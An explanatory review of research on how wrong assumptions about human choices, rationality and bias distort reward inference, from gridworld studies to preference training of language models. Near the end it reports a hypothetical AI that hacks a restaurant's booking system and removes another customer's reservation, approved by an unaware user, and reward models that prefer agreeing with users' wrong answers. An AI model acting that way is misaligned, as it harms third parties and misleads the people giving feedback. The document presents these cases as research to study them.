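*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of someone buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

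When a person compares two robot movements, the robot knows both options, but a demonstration of a task shows it only what the person did, so it has to assume what else they could have done. It may assume that they have abilities they lack, or that they noticed things they overlooked.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes with a letter and a number. The letter depends on which sets contain the best option overall, judged by the person's true objective. It is A if both the person's set and the robot's assumed set contain that option, and B if only the robot's set does. The number describes how the sets overlap. The mean regrets come from simulations described below.

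| Class | Robot's assumed options | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Only some of the person's real options | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | All the real options, plus others | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the real options, plus others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | All the real options, plus others | Robot's set only | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the real options, plus others | Robot's set only | 2.059 |

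B1 can't occur, because a set made up of the person's real options can't contain one the person lacked. The classification also leaves out cases where the person chooses an option missing from the robot's set. The robot would then detect that its assumptions were wrong and could fall back on a safe default.

To see how B3 misleads a robot, suppose a person has to cross either 5 or 6 squares of lava. They dislike lava, so they cross 5. The robot considers two possible objectives, one that subtracts a point for each lava square and one that adds a point. It treats them as equally plausible and uses β = 1.

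| Options the robot assumes | Probability of 5 if the person dislikes lava | Probability of 5 if the person likes lava | Belief that the person likes lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 6 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 1, 2 or 5 (B3) | 0.013 | 0.94 | 99% |
| 1, 2, 5 or 6 (B2) | 0.013 | 0.26 | 95% |

With the correct options, the robot is 73% sure that the person dislikes lava. If it assumes the options were 1, 2 and 5, the person seems to have chosen as much lava as possible, and the robot becomes 99% sure of the opposite.

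Freedman and colleagues trace the worst errors to cases where the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. They point out that this can't happen in B2 if the person had at least two options, because the robot's set then includes the worse option that the person rejected. The peanut shopper had only one option. If they would have preferred the cheaper pack, the robot infers the opposite of their preference, even though this is a B2 case.

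### What the simulations found

The simulations used four gridworlds, maps of 20 by 20 squares with lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person chose the best route in their choice set, and the robot inferred from it how much they cared about lava and about time. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets per map, for 24 runs. Regret was how much worse the robot did, by the true objective, than a robot that had used the correct choice set for its inference.

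The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to the robot's score. B3 had a mean regret of 2.059 because occasional runs went very badly. Its worst run lost 24.7 points, on a map where reaching the goal was worth 2. That run alone accounts for half of the class's total regret, so the mean would probably change a lot if someone repeated the experiment. The worst B2 run lost only 1.6 points.

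A fifth gridworld tested a more realistic mistake. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of the route, so the simulated person considered only routes that finished there. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It misread the person's long path through lava, and the regret was 0.666. This appears to be a B2 error, with about three times the average regret for that class in the random runs.

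### When mistakes cancel out

Mean regret was close to zero in the A classes, and Freedman and colleagues proved that it is exactly zero in expectation under two conditions. Each mistake must be as likely as its reverse, in which the person's real options and the robot's assumed options are swapped, and the person must make the same choice from either set.

Suppose the real options are X, but the robot assumes Y and does 3 points worse than if it had assumed X. Now suppose the real options are Y and the robot assumes X. If it sees the same choice, each assumption leads to the same inference as before, so the robot's mistake gains 3 points. The loss and the gain average to zero. A mistake can help because one demonstration leaves the robot uncertain, and a wrong assumption may happen to move it closer to the truth.

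Swapping the sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error, which is why the two regrets are 0.04 and −0.04. The B classes don't meet the conditions, because a person who had the robot's options would have chosen something better.

Real mistakes probably tend to go in one direction. For example, a designer who forgets that shoppers overlook things will overestimate their options every time. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic, and they planned to test sets based on actual human biases.

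They tentatively advise designers to assume a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the lava example, though, adding the missing option of 6 lowers the robot's belief that the person likes lava only from 99% to 95%. Each added option may also be one the person didn't have, like the cheaper peanuts. They also suggest that the robot look for implausible combinations of options and feedback and check them with the person.

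The experiments did not estimate β, but the method implies that estimating it might not catch a B3 error. If the options are 1, 2 and 5, someone who likes lava would almost certainly choose 5, so choosing 5 looks rational and supports a high β. A "none of these" hypothesis that started at 10% would fall to 7%. Including 6 helps, because someone who likes lava would have chosen it instead of 5. The best-fitting β is then only about 0.4, which is at least a weak warning.

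A robot whose model ruled out anyone liking lava would have detected the problem, because it would have given the choice of 5 a probability of 0.013, about 25 times lower than chance.

### How accurate a human model has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked more generally whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward. If it doesn't, learning rewards from people looks hopeless, because nobody will ever have a perfect model of them.

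They proved that a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can ruin its estimate of what the person prefers. In a simplified version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot infers whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person picks 1, so the robot infers a strong preference for high numbers. In fact the person prefers low numbers but is unusually drawn to a tiny interval next to 1. If that interval covers a millionth of the range and attracts them a thousand times as strongly as it otherwise would, they choose from it only about once in a thousand times. The robot's model therefore predicts their behaviour almost perfectly, even though its estimate of their preference is about as wrong as it can be.

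By the theorem, such a person can exist for any set of observations if the actions are continuous. But the quirk has to occur exactly where the observations fall. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, so they looked for a condition that rules it out.

Their condition is *strong log-concavity*. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, c. This means that an action which has become less likely as the parameter rises can't become more likely again later. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. If the condition holds and the data point to a single best reward, then:

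expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the human model

The model error is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the model error halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by about 29%. If c is very small, the limit may be too high to be useful.

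Sensible behaviour can violate the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is best if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In gridworlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood the physics or were still learning. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real players and trained a program to imitate them. These players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The more of this imitation they mixed into the robot's human model, the better the robot inferred where the landing pad was.

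This test was fairly easy because the robot had only one number to infer, and every change moved its model straight towards the behaviour it was meant to explain. Researchers who try to improve a model of real people don't know which changes will bring it closer to how people behave.

### Which errors matter most

An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), suggests that a rough correction for a person's biases may be enough. It simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. A robot that treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias often let the robot do much better, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

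A person's bias can help a robot learn their preferences if the robot understands the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so the robot learned almost nothing about which of four preferences they had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour removed about half of the robot's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they could not have checked the robot's answers against a real person's true reward.

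Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, studied the problem independently and were less optimistic. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), they reported that the Boltzmann model generally tolerates moderate misspecification, but that no standard model tolerates an error in the assumed effects of actions or in the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a person values later rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even an arbitrarily small error of either kind can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one.

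A reward can contain terms that cancel out. Suppose it gives 90 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving one step later. For a person who values each step at 90% of the one before, the total is zero, so no one can tell from their behaviour whether the reward includes these terms. If the person values each step at 91% of the one before, the total is −1, or −1 million if the terms are a million times larger.

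Hong and colleagues proved that the damage from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error. Their result and Skalse and Abate's seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including those with hidden cancelling terms, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is not excluded. But a designer who restricts the rewards may exclude what the person wants, as happened with the robot arm.

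Skalse and Abate also object to measuring reward error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters but not the best behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs have nearly the same parameters but lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged that better measures exist.

A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's framework, which assumes unlimited data, because it only rescales the reward. But a robot learning from one push needs a reasonable β to decide how much to change its estimate of the reward.

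### Dragan's conclusions and language models

In her December 2023 talk, Dragan said log-concavity is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost". She concluded that better human models will probably lead to better reward models. She also said she had made very little progress in modelling people despite years of trying, and hoped large AI models could help.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (October 2024), Dragan discussed what uncertainty about the reward can fix. If people like chatbot answers that happen to contain emojis, a system that commits to one reward may learn to put emojis everywhere, while a system that remains uncertain can allow that people may have liked something else about those answers. But uncertainty doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased. In one of her examples, a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant.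 The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name, and the user, who sees only the reservation, approves.

Recent work on language models supports both conclusions, with some qualifications. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated annotators who preferred an answer with a reasoning error to the correct one three times out of four. The usual preference model can fit these choices perfectly by scoring the wrong answer 1.1 points higher at β = 1. With β fixed, the trained language model gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time. None of the several fixed values they tried helped, because using the same β for every comparison leaves the wrong answer with the higher score, whatever the value.

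Horter and colleagues then had another language model judge whether each choice reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β for choices that probably did. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before any training. This supports Dragan's hope that large models can improve models of humans, but only where the judge detects the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge detected best, and by at most one point for the four it detected at close to chance.

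Reward models trained on real preferences also have biases, some easier to remove than others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. They reduced biases about an answer's length, position and expressions of doubt by removing a simple pattern from each model's internal activity. This didn't work for the tendency to agree with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Attempts to remove this tendency also made the models agree less with users who were right.

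This resembles Dragan's distinction between spurious correlations and biased feedback, but Fein and colleagues did not trace the biases to the people who gave the feedback. They also found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, penalised long correct answers.

Another approach relies less on the preference model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs either a correct preference model or a correct *reference policy* (the starting model's probabilities for different answers), but not both. This protects against using the wrong formula for people's choices, but it doesn't identify which choices people would regret if they knew more.

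Differences between people are also lost in comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers aren't enough to identify different types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers.

*BA-DPO* (2026), a method for correcting annotators' biases, has a related limit. Preference data can show that one annotator favours long answers more than another. If all annotators favour length equally, the data can't show whether they share a bias or whether longer answers are better. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a bias, and the paper recommends involving the people affected.
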